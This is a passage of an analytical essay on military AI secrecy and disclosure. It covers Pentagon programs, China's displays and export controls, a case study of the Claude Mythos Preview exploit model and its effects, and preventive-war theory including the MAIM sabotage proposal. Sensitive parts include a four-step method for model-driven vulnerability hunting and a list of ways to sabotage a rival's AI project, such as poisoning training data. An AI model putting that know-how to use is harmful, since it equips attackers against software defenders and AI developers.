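Creating a new military command is more expensive. On September 30 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programs under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials want to nominate a commander by January 7, 2027, and have the command working by October 1. The command needs legislation from Congress, though Hegseth could delegate some existing powers to it without a new law. If Congress approves and funds the command, China will have better reason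 to believe that the United States intends to fight with large numbers of drones, but it still won't know how well the drones work.

### What the Pentagon withheld

Hegseth's public memo has a classified annex that covers further AI initiatives. The memo itself orders officials to measure how quickly the armed forces adopt AI, how much they use it and how it affects their missions. Project leaders must show their progress every month to the deputy secretary and another senior official, so the public can read the targets but not the results. As with the space weapons announcement that September and much of the national cyber strategy, the Pentagon publicized its efforts but kept the details of performance and methods secret.

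The government also keeps its testing of frontier models secret. In June Trump signed an order encouraging developers to give the government access to advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had asked for 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The order also provides for classified benchmarks, according to *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. In early November The Information, a technology news site, reported that the administration was refusing to release information on the testing framework.

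Keeping the test questions secret makes cheating harder and keeps rivals from learning which abilities worry the government most. These reasons apply less to the framework's rules, such as who decides that a model is too dangerous and what a company can do if it disagrees. Publishing those rules would not help anyone pass a test. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that members of Congress called the government's AI strategy "ad-hoc" in August, when the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures.

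The Super Intelligence Office disclosed less about its staff while it was advertising its new name. Its website as the CDAO had named the directors of its main programs and several deputies. By late November the new site listed only Stanley and his principal deputy. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, asked who was running the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI software for combining intelligence and following a battle. Spokespeople would not say. An anonymous source said that the previous director had left and that several other senior posts were empty. If so, the Pentagon may have been withholding names to hide vacancies rather than to protect people.

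### China's parade and export controls

China showed many of its uncrewed weapons on September 3, 2025, at a parade in Beijing for the eightieth anniversary of the end of the Second World War. They included stealthy drones designed to fly alongside piloted fighters, armed ground vehicles, four-legged robots and torpedo-shaped underwater drones almost as long as a tennis court. Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong Un watched with Xi Jinping. Chinese officials had said all the weapons on display were already in service.

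Chinese military doctrine gives displays of this kind an important role. *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from China's Academy of Military Science, teaches that deterrence needs strength, the will to use it and an opponent who knows about both. It lists displays of advanced weapons as one way to inform the opponent. The Chinese concept of deterrence is broader than the American one. In *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, Sacks (2023) explains that Chinese scholars combine deterring an opponent from acting with compelling it to act. Some have written about using limited force as a demonstration, but Sacks worries that they say little about which displays an opponent might mistake for the start of an attack.

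A parade reveals even less about AI than about missiles, because foreign analysts can't see the software that is supposed to steer a drone when an enemy jams its radio.

Sacks imagines a naval blockade by autonomous weapons that will attack any ship that comes too close. The outcome depends on whether the weapons work predictably and whether the defender has convinced the approaching side that they do.

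| | **The attacker is convinced** | **The attacker is not convinced** |
|---|---|---|
| **The weapons work predictably** | Tripwire deterrence | Single-side uncertainty |
| **The weapons are unpredictable** | Tripwire bluff | Brinkmanship |

Sacks considers tripwire deterrence the most stable of the four because both sides know what will happen if the ships keep coming. Single-side uncertainty is dangerous because the attacker may sail into weapons that work as the defender warned. An observer can't tell from a parade whether a tripwire is real or a bluff. A live exercise against jamming would be better evidence, but it would also show the observer how the weapons respond to it.

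He argues that revealing a new autonomous weapon in a large exercise may deter China more than hiding it would. Chinese observers would see that American commanders have more options, and might infer that the United States was hiding something even better. That inference depends on a US reputation for holding back its best weapons. If China thought the Pentagon was showing everything it had, the exercise could reassure Chinese planners instead.

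China hides much of the same information as the United States, including how many autonomous weapons it has and how they perform. Outsiders can learn some of it from companies and purchasing records. In October 2025 Reuters reported that the state-owned arms maker Norinco had unveiled a military vehicle that could drive itself at 50 kilometers an hour using AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek. These sources show what the armed forces want to buy or what companies want to sell them, which may be much more advanced than what soldiers can use.

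The Chinese government has also moved to control the spread of the underlying technology. On October 16, 2026, it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but does not cover foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft also exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases. Exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until a final list takes effect, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

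Under these draft rules, foreigners could still see what a Chinese model can do, but China would keep more control over the model itself. This is close to Holmes's advice to show what a weapon can do and withhold the technical data. The protection would be incomplete, because foreign developers could still copy some of the model's abilities through distillation. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and one aim was to prevent misuse, so the draft is weak evidence that China is becoming more secretive about military AI in particular.

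### Secrecy and display for other reasons

A government may hide a capability because few of its own officials know about it. Because of special access programs, an expert on the new B-21 bomber may know nothing about secret cyber or space weapons. Green and Long report that a few "super-users" can see every such program in the Defense Department, but they may lack access to the intelligence agencies' programs. The people who know about both sets of programs are usually senior and too busy to compare them in detail.

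Green and Long's advice on when to reveal a capability is hard to follow for an official who can't see the other secret programs. That official may keep secret a tool that has three substitutes or reveal one that has none. Green and Long suggest a single committee for all these programs, with a small full-time staff who have broad access. The staff would add to the number of people who could leak secrets.

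Officials also classify a lot of information out of habit. Hicks admitted in 2023 that "the department does over-classify", according to the Department of Defense's *Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks Media Round Table*. Officials can lose their jobs for releasing a real secret but are unlikely to be punished for hiding something harmless. The schedule for disclosing Replicator also depended partly on paperwork. The Defense Innovation Unit, which coordinated the program, had never received the authority to classify information, so another office had to write the rules, which took longer than planned.

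In October 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg blamed "dysfunction" in the classification system for trapping useful data and slowing the release of information. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) describes Feinberg's order to test an AI system that would help decide what to classify. The Pentagon has a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security thinks automation could reduce errors, but he warns that it could also produce them faster. An adversary might also work out a secret by combining many individually harmless documents.

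Governments can have equally ordinary reasons for displaying their programs. Hicks wanted to launch Replicator in public partly to stop Pentagon officials from delaying it or watering it down. She also needed support from Congress, which had to approve the money. Hicks and Sherman estimate that the budget law Congress passed in July 2025 put $4 billion to $8 billion into the kinds of drones Replicator had promoted. The publicity may have helped, although the war in Ukraine had already given Congress a strong reason to fund cheap drones.

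Some messages that sound like warnings to a rival are meant for the Pentagon's own staff. In Federal News Network's *CDAO's Andrew Mapes on accelerating AI adoption departmentwide* (2026), Mapes, the AI office's second-in-command, said that moving the office under the department's research chief sent "strong signals to the department" that AI was a priority. China could hear this and learn little about American weapons.

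Companies want publicity too. Many of Replicator's suppliers were young firms that needed to show investors they had won military contracts. The Defense Innovation Unit wanted to name more of them than the Pentagon did, hoping to convince technology companies that the military was a good customer. A rival should discount announcements meant to win funding or investors, because officials and companies would probably make them even if the drones were mediocre.

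### Public accountability and its costs

Secrecy can hide a program's failures as well as its strengths. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2025), a briefing for American legislators, says that some members of Congress had trouble getting information about Replicator. It warns that a lack of information could raise doubts about whether the Pentagon had properly analyzed the program's costs and abilities. Hicks and Sherman concede that they might have avoided some criticism by announcing the total cost sooner.

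The argument for openness is stronger when AI helps decide whom to attack. In his memo, Hegseth tells the department to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't reliably do what its users intend. If a government knowingly takes this risk, its citizens have good reason to ask how often its systems fail and who is responsible. Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official, told Vincent that the identity of Maven's director "isn't a minor detail". Another former official warned that without transparency the military could misuse AI and create security problems at home and abroad.

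Openness might also make rivals less nervous. Sacks points out that secrecy makes it hard to tell whether an autonomous weapon is meant for attack or defense, so each side may prepare for the worst. A government could publish the limits it sets on such weapons without describing how they work. But a rival can't check from outside whether a drone's software obeys those limits, so it may not believe the statement.

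Even a short answer can reveal something useful. In 2023 a Pentagon spokeswoman would not say whether the department was formally reviewing any fully autonomous lethal weapon, as Bajak reports in *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (2023). From a "yes", Americans would have learned that their government was close to a serious moral decision, and China would have learned that such a weapon might soon be ready. Foreign spies can also use the names of program directors to choose whom to watch, though the AI office had published many of those names before removing them.

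The usual compromise is to brief Congress in secret, as Hicks did on Replicator. This protects the details, but voters can't judge whether their representatives asked good questions. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could also require regular reports or ask the Government Accountability Office, its auditing agency, to review the program. Auditors can read classified records and publish only their conclusions. In 2025 they could have said publicly whether Replicator had met its goal, without identifying any secret drones. But China would have learned the answer too, and news of a shortfall might have undone some of the deterrence Hicks hoped to gain by announcing the program.

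## The public disclosure of Claude Mythos Preview as a test case

Governments choose what to reveal about their own military AI, but they do not always control what companies announce. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that could find flaws in widely used software and write working attacks on them with almost no human help. The company published test results but did not release the model to the public. It gave selected defenders access through a program called Project Glasswing so they could fix their software before attackers had a similar tool.

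This was a partial disclosure much like the ones Holmes recommends, because Anthropic showed what the model could do but kept the model itself. According to the theories of disclosure, such an announcement should prompt countermeasures and copying, and might also deter some attacks or alarm rival governments. Eight months of events offer some evidence on each point, although many of them had other possible causes.

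### What Anthropic showed

Carlini and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview try to turn flaws in Mozilla's Firefox browser into working exploits. Opus 4.6, the earlier model, had found the flaws, and Mozilla had already patched them. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

The researchers also ran the models on about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects. They graded the worst crash each model could cause on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 meant complete control of the program. Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and never went higher, while Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten fully patched programs.

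Some of the flaws Mythos Preview found were very old, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Anthropic ran the model on OpenBSD about a thousand times for less than $20,000 in total, and also found several dozen other flaws. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a way into a system overnight and had a working exploit the next morning.

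Others have confirmed parts of this. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Britain's AI Security Institute found a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6.

In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, and calls the program "a fantastic PR move". But most of Mythos's advantage in Anthropic's tests was in exploiting flaws, which is harder than finding them. The British results also make the improvement hard to dismiss as publicity.

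### A company's decision

Anthropic, not a government, decided to announce the model. Krishnan (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s Nuclear Bomb* that the company briefed the Commerce Department and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) before the launch. CISA helps protect American banks, power plants and other important services from hackers. Two weeks after the announcement, CISA still did not have access to the model, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, although more than 40 other organizations did.

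The Pentagon probably did not plan the announcement as a display of American strength. It had been trying since February to cut Anthropic off because the company would not let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

Anthropic did not fully control the timing either. Krishnan reports that the company accidentally exposed the model in a publicly accessible data store before it was ready to announce it. By April Anthropic could no longer count on complete secrecy, so it was choosing between a planned disclosure and rumors.

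### How quickly defenders fixed the flaws

Anthropic's public dashboard tracks the flaws that its models have found in open-source software, whose code anyone can inspect and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic first published the figures in May and updated them in November.

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Flaws reported to maintainers** | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| **Known to be patched** | 97 | 629 |
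| **Share patched** | 6% | 12% |
| **Not known to be patched** | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to work through the remaining reports, even if no new ones arrived.

The true backlog is probably smaller. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, so some may be wrong, and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. Maintainers also rate many of the flaws less serious than the models do. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared Claude's and the maintainers' ratings of the same findings. Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3 percent. Garrity also found that the dashboard counted 421 patched flaws when Anthropic's detailed ledger showed 202.

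Anthropic said in May that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw. That average understates the time needed because it covers only finished patches, and maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported by then. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they needed more time.

Companies that fix their own code, such as Mozilla, have moved faster. After one month, the Glasswing partners had together found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software. Businesses using Claude Security, a separate Anthropic product, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a weaker model that anyone could buy. The disclosure therefore led to countermeasures, but mostly at companies that could order their own engineers to make the repairs.

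The repairs did not reduce Mythos's ability to find new flaws, but American agencies may have lost some flaws they were saving for use against China. They could have lost some of them even without Anthropic's reports, because in 18 of the cases Anthropic has revealed, someone had patched the flaw before the company reported it.

### 360's rival tool

On June 24 the Chinese security firm 360 presented an AI tool called Tulongfeng at a conference in Beijing. Its founder, Zhou Hongyi, described it as an answer to Mythos. According to Quartz, the company said the tool had found 3,432 flaws and that Chinese authorities had confirmed 105 of them. Reuters could not verify these claims.

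The confirmed flaws are about 3 percent of the total. Many of the others may be real but not yet reviewed. The figures are still weaker evidence than Anthropic's, because the only named reviewer is a government with an interest in making Chinese technology look strong.

Zhou admitted that Chinese models still had "a 20%-30% gap in base capability". He did not tie the figure to a particular test, so it is hard to interpret. The admission is somewhat more believable than his other claims because it makes his own side look weaker, but it also supported his argument that China needed to invest in this work immediately. He said 360 made up for the gap by combining several models with its own security knowledge and automated tools. He compared the American approach to raising a genius hacker and his own to organizing a professional team.

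The Chinese company 360 made similar claims before Anthropic announced Mythos, which suggests that it didn't copy the idea from Anthropic. Insurance Journal's *China’s 360 Hunts Software Flaws With AI, Echoing Mythos* (2026) describes a report from April 22, two weeks after the announcement. By then 360 had been saying for months that an AI agent had found close to 1,000 unknown flaws, including some in Microsoft Office.

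Eugenio Benincasa of ETH Zurich, who wrote the April report, thought 360's system fell short of the abilities Anthropic described. According to it-daily's *AI vulnerability scanning*, he found it closer to Google's Big Sleep, which speeds up individual stages of the work but does not run the whole process by itself. He also thought 360 was presenting itself as a direct competitor to Mythos. The Mythos announcement may have affected 360's advertising more than its research.

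The claimed total more than tripled between April and June. Competition with Anthropic could have contributed, but so could better models, more computing power or a looser way of counting.

Other developers already had good reason to look for software flaws with AI. On March 6, a month before the announcement, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that Opus 4.6 had found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks. By then, Anthropic had also used Claude to find more than 500 unknown flaws in open-source software.

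The April report still gave copiers some help. It showed how much better the results could become, and it described a simple method:

1. Put a program and its source code in an isolated environment.
2. Have the model rank the program's files by how likely they are to contain a flaw.
3. Run a copy of the model on each file, starting with the most promising.
4. Have another copy check whether each reported flaw is real and important.

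The method is of little use without a very capable model, which Anthropic did not release. But the company said it had not trained Mythos Preview specifically for this work. The ability came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, which every leading developer is pursuing anyway. Jie Tang, who founded the Chinese AI company Z.ai, expects a Chinese model of this class before the first quarter of 2027.

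Announcing the model may also have made it a more attractive target for thieves. Unauthorized users accessed it through a contractor, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026). Semafor reported that the White House feared a group linked to China had gained access, but TechYes notes that the White House did not confirm this.

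American officials have accused Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, of distilling leading American models to build its Kimi K3. China's commerce ministry rejects the accusation in a statement translated by CSET, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. Either way, Anthropic's April report would have been of little use for distillation.

### The NSA's reported use of the model

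Axios first reported on April 19 that the National Security Agency was using Mythos Preview, citing two anonymous sources. One said the agency was among the organizations with access that Anthropic had not named. Neither the NSA nor the Pentagon confirmed the story, and Reuters could not immediately verify it (*National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports*, 2026). At that point, the public did not know whether the agency was using the model to protect American networks or attack foreign ones.

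In June the Financial Times reported that the model could help the NSA break into networks in countries such as China and Iran. Tom's Hardware recounts that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency, but the Financial Times' sources did not know whether the engineers were helping with active operations.

The fullest account is a New York Times article, which The Philadelphia Inquirer republished in August as *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). Officials told the Times that the NSA was using Mythos on an "experimental" basis to test the American military's defenses and to look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. One recently departed official said that shutting it off would have been "unilateral disarmament". The article does not establish that the NSA has used Mythos in a successful attack.

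Senator Mark Warner made the most dramatic public claim, telling a hearing on June 11 that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed this to the head of the NSA. But an anonymous official later told the Associated Press only that the model had identified certain flaws within hours, which did not mean it had exploited them that quickly. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says* adds that the NSA declined to comment. A foreign government that heard only Warner's version would have overestimated what the test showed.

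The government probably did not intend these disclosures as a signal to China. The NSA said nothing, and most of the details came from unnamed people. Some of them may have wanted to embarrass the Pentagon, which was arguing in court that Anthropic's products endangered national security while one of its own agencies used them.

The effect still resembles Israel's nuclear opacity, since rivals now have good reason to believe in an ability that the NSA has not confirmed. But the government managed its silence far less carefully than Israel has. In June it ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners from using the company's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic responded by disabling them for all customers. Even parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The government lifted the ban after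 about two weeks.

### Whether any rival held back

There is no public evidence that the announcement led China or any other rival to cancel or reduce its cyber operations. Because a government that abandoned an attack would be unlikely to say so, this lack of evidence only weakly suggests that nobody was deterred. But the announcement was poorly suited to deterrence. Anthropic did not threaten anyone, and American officials did not say which actions they would answer with Mythos.

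Project Glasswing could in principle deter by denial, because attacks on well-patched software are less likely to succeed. But only about an eighth of the reported open-source flaws had been patched by November, so that effect was probably small.

The best evidence that the model influenced Beijing's thinking is the New York Times report that some Chinese officials had begun privately discussing forms of arms control. Evan Medeiros, a former White House official, thinks Chinese officials see a gap that may favor the United States. He notes that they have refused to engage on nuclear weapons and missile defense but "appear more interested in the case of AI".

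A country that is behind has reason to want limits on the leader, whether or not it is afraid to act. China also set conditions for talks. On August 30, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster demanded proof that American AI companies faced the same safety, disclosure and audit rules, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026).

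China did refrain from retaliating against Anthropic that summer, but apparently for a different reason. Sources cited in The Standard's *China fears US uses AI models as weapons* said Beijing wanted a friendly atmosphere before Xi Jinping's planned visit to the United States in September. Meanwhile, Beijing was preparing sanctions and other measures in case Washington acted against Chinese companies.

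### Alarm in China and the United States

Zhou used the language of nuclear deterrence to present Tulongfeng. The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos* quotes him calling Mythos's abilities the "cyber-nuclear weapons of the AI era". He said nuclear powers had avoided nuclear war because they deterred each other, and that China needed an equivalent deterrent in cyberspace. He also warned of "one-sided transparency", in which the United States could search Chinese systems for flaws but China could not do the same to American systems.

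Zhou was selling a product that he said would solve this problem, so he had a reason to exaggerate the threat. He also sits on China's top political advisory body, which gives his opinion some weight but does not make it government policy. According to The Standard's sources, Chinese officials were also worried that models like Mythos could serve as offensive weapons, and they asked why Anthropic had denied China access for normal purposes.

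Americans made the same comparison. Krishnan's article called the model "Anthropic's nuclear moment" more than two months before Zhou's speech, although he did not think the model was as destructive as a nuclear bomb. The CIA director, John Ratcliffe, has said it would "not be misplaced" to describe AI's capabilities as "akin to digital nuclear weapons". A Chinese official who wanted evidence that Washington saw these models as weapons could cite Ratcliffe without mentioning Anthropic.

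Zhou cited the American ban on foreign access to Fable 5, a limited version of Mythos that Anthropic had released widely in June, as proof that Washington wanted "an absolute monopoly" on the capability. He treated the company and the government as partners even though they were fighting each other in court. CSET warned that foreign officials might misread a company's announcement in much the same way.

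### The rise in AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026

Cyberattacks by people using AI increased sharply a few months after these events. On November 24 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. On December 5 the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek.

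These attacks are a reason to doubt that fear of American AI has made hackers in general more cautious. They are weaker evidence about the Chinese government, because the totals do not separate its attacks from those by criminals and other governments. The Japanese figures count every breach through unauthorized access, and investigators only suspect that AI played a part in many of them.

The British agency's description suggests that the Mythos announcement did not cause the attacks, despite their timing. The attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. Their methods were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but they were not new and did not require a model that can discover a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. The agency thought that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of the attacks.

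Hackers were already using AI before April. Krishnan describes a campaign, discovered by Anthropic in 2025, in which Chinese state-sponsored groups used Claude against about thirty organizations. The announcement may have encouraged some attackers to try AI, but much of the increase would probably have happened anyway as open models improved.

### Time for defenders or a justification for rivals

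Anthropic argues that the disclosure gave defenders time before other developers caught up, which the company expected to take six to 18 months. The repairs at Mozilla and other partners support this. The benefit was much smaller for organizations outside the program. Krishnan argues that defenders have to fix every flaw because attackers need only one. He points out that most water utilities and hospital networks lack the money and staff to act quickly on what such a model finds, and that operators can't halt a nuclear reactor every time its software needs a patch.

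This is a good argument that the head start was too short, but a weaker one for secrecy, because not knowing about Mythos would not have made a water utility any safer.

The evidence that the announcement helped some defenders is stronger than the evidence that it changed what China was building. The opposing view is that it gave rivals a goal and an excuse to build similar tools. It did give Zhou a better sales pitch, but 360 was already working on the technology. Much of the alarm was also about what the American government did afterward, including the ban on foreign users and the NSA's reported search for weaknesses in Chinese networks.

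Anthropic could have given the model to the same companies under confidentiality agreements and announced nothing. The partners could have fixed the same flaws, and Zhou would have had less to cite. But dozens of organizations would have had to keep a secret that Anthropic had already accidentally revealed once. If it had leaked again, foreign intelligence services would have learned about the model while most of the people who maintain the world's software still had no warning.

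## Whether a visible AI lead invites preventive attack

The disclosure of Mythos worried officials in Beijing, but a model that finds software flaws does not threaten China's survival. Some strategists fear that a later AI system could, because it would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others. A rival that expected such a lead might launch a preventive attack, meaning an attack to stop another state from becoming stronger later. A state that displays its AI lead to deter war could therefore provoke one.

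### Why a rising state's promises may not hold

Fearon's problem of private information explains wars that better information might have prevented. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that states can also fight when neither is hiding anything. One of his examples is Britain before the Second World War, which became readier to fight as it learned more about Hitler's aims. In 1938 a senior Foreign Office official thought Hitler might want more than Austria and the German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia, but warned against rushing to that conclusion. By late August 1939 the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, could see no way of accommodating him.

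Preventive war is a case of this kind. Suppose a rising state and a declining state are dividing something worth 100 a year. A war now would permanently destroy a fifth of it, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest, so the declining state can expect 0.5 × 80 = 40 a year from fighting. Next year the rising state's chance of winning will increase to 80 percent. It could then expect 64 a year from a war, so it will demand at least that much and leave its rival with 36 or less. The declining state therefore does better by attacking now.

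The rising and declining states would both prefer an even split, which gives each 50. But once the rising state can get 64 by fighting, it has no reason to settle for 50, and the declining state knows this in advance. Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* points out that both sides would like a guarantee against later exploitation but know it would be worthless. The rising state could not solve this by handing over the whole 100 in the first year if the declining state cares enough about later years.

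For patient states, Powell's condition for war in this example is

Δ > *d* / (1 − *d*),

where Δ is the increase in the rising state's chance of winning and *d* is the share of the prize that war destroys. When *d* is 0.2, an increase of more than 25 percentage points leads to war. When *d* is 0.5, the increase would have to exceed 100 points, which is impossible. This should be reassuring about nuclear powers, because a war between them would destroy far more than half of what they are fighting over.

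A decisive strategic advantage would remove that reassurance. The formula assumes that war is as destructive next year as it is now, but a state with such an advantage could win later with little destruction. Suppose a war now would destroy half the prize, so the declining state expects only 25 from it. If the leader could later win for certain and lose only 5, it could demand 95. The declining state would then be left with 5, so it would choose to fight now, even in a war this destructive.

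### How suspicion led to the Iraq war

In Powell's basic example, the balance of power shifts by itself, as it might when one economy grows faster than another. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, observe that most large and rapid shifts come from military investments, which governments choose to make. If rivals can see the investment perfectly, they can threaten to attack before it shifts the balance, so the government has no reason to begin and there is no war. But if rivals might miss the investment, the government may be tempted to finish in secret and present them with the result. Rivals who know this may attack on suspicion alone.

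Debs and Monteiro (2013), in *What Caused the Iraq War?*, use this theory to explain the American invasion of 2003. They think the United States' main aim was to stop a suspected nuclear program. The United States wanted proof that no program existed, but the findings of the inspectors who returned to Iraq in late 2002 were ambiguous, and Iraq had its own reasons for leaving the matter in doubt.

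The decision to attack can be put as a simple inequality. A government gains by attacking when

*q* × *V* > *c*,

where *q* is the chance that the rival has a hidden program, *V* is the loss if that program succeeds and *c* is the cost of attacking. If *V* is 100 and *c* is 10, the government should attack when it thinks *q* is above 10 percent. If a terrorist attack leads it to raise *V* to 1,000, a 1 percent suspicion is enough. Debs and Monteiro argue that September 11 had roughly this effect on American leaders, who also lost confidence that their intelligence agencies would give warning in time.

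The inequality also helps explain why the United States did not invade North Korea, which did have a nuclear weapons program. North Korea's artillery within range of Seoul made *c* much higher. *V* was lower because the United States already had few military options there.

The political scientist David Lake disagrees with this account. He thinks American leaders deceived themselves by ignoring evidence that Iraq had ended its weapons programs and by failing to find out what the war would cost. If Lake is right, the case is more worrying for AI, because a government under pressure may misjudge weak evidence as well as act on it.

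An AI lead partly resembles both kinds of power shift. A government can choose to start a secret military project, and a rival could try to deter it. But much of the American lead comes from companies competing for customers, and Washington could not easily give that up, even under threat from China.

### The threat to sabotage a rival's AI

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) try to turn the danger of preventive attack into a form of deterrence. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), any state that bids for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage its project before it succeeds.

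*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the dangerous project is one that aims at superintelligence. According to the paper, a state could get there quickly by having AI systems do all the research needed to build better AI systems, which it calls an intelligence recursion. Rivals would fear such a project because the state could dominate them if it kept control of the resulting AI, and the AI might destroy everyone if it did not.

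The rivals could respond in steps:

1. They spy on the developer's messages, staff and buildings.
2. They secretly damage the project, for example by tampering with training data or making chips fail more often.
3. They openly attack data centers or the power plants that supply them, using cyber weapons.
4. They bomb or fire missiles at the same targets.
5. They threaten things that have nothing to do with AI.

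Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a state could protect itself. Above-ground data centers cannot withstand hypersonic missiles. Building one underground could take three to five times as long and push the project's cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Spies and hackers could still get in.

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. But nuclear retaliation comes after an attack, while sabotage under MAIM comes before the rival has attacked anyone. That makes it closer to the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear program than to the Cold War standoff. American officials also seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s.

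The threat of attack works only if each state can follow its rivals' progress. A state that can't tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one may attack a data center that runs a shopping assistant, or do nothing until it is too late. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want governments to agree on which acts would provoke which responses, build data centers far from cities, and allow inspections. They suggest that AI inspectors could examine a project's code and report only whether it complied. They also want states to promise not to fortify their data centers, much as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defenses against nuclear missiles.

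MAIM resembles the peaceful case in Debs and Monteiro's theory, because rivals can deter a project they can see. Critics mostly doubt that AI projects will be visible enough, or sabotage effective enough, for deterrence to work.

### Objections to MAIM and a reply

Jason Ross Arnold makes the case about visibility in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). He has four objections:

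- Chips and data centers are an unreliable guide to progress. He cites DeepSeek, whose cheaply developed R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025.
- A breakthrough may come too fast for spies to detect it and leaders to respond.
- The work is spread over many companies and sites. He counts at least a dozen American developers of frontier models.
- Spying to monitor a project looks the same as spying to copy it, so the monitoring itself can raise tensions.

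Overestimating or underestimating a rival's AI progress could be disastrous. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a race to superintelligence. They might also miss a new design that put China ahead. Arnold worries that each side will think the other is about to attack and so try to attack first. He adds that a state afraid of sabotage has good reason to spread false information that makes its AI look weaker than it is.

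David Abecassis, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors halting the development of superintelligence, accepts that states will not sit by while a rival races ahead. But he argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the threat of attack fails several standard conditions for deterrence. One condition is a red line, a limit that both sides understand and the deterring side can monitor. Fully automated AI research is a poor red line because it comes too late. Companies also approach it gradually, as their models take over a little more of the research each month, so no single step clearly justifies an attack.

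Inspections could help, but Abecassis finds the argument for them circular. A state is supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage, yet it can't make a precise threat until it learns from inspections what the rival is doing.

He also doubts that sabotage would stop a determined state. Engineers save copies of a model during training and can restore them. Even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he describes, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's projects, but both continued at a slower pace. A state that expects to gain lasting dominance may accept a delay. Its rivals would then have to threaten wider punishment, which would raise the risk of war. Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in one place, because outsiders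 can see these activities more easily. That would also delay many of AI's benefits.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the prediction into three claims and gives his own probability for each, on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
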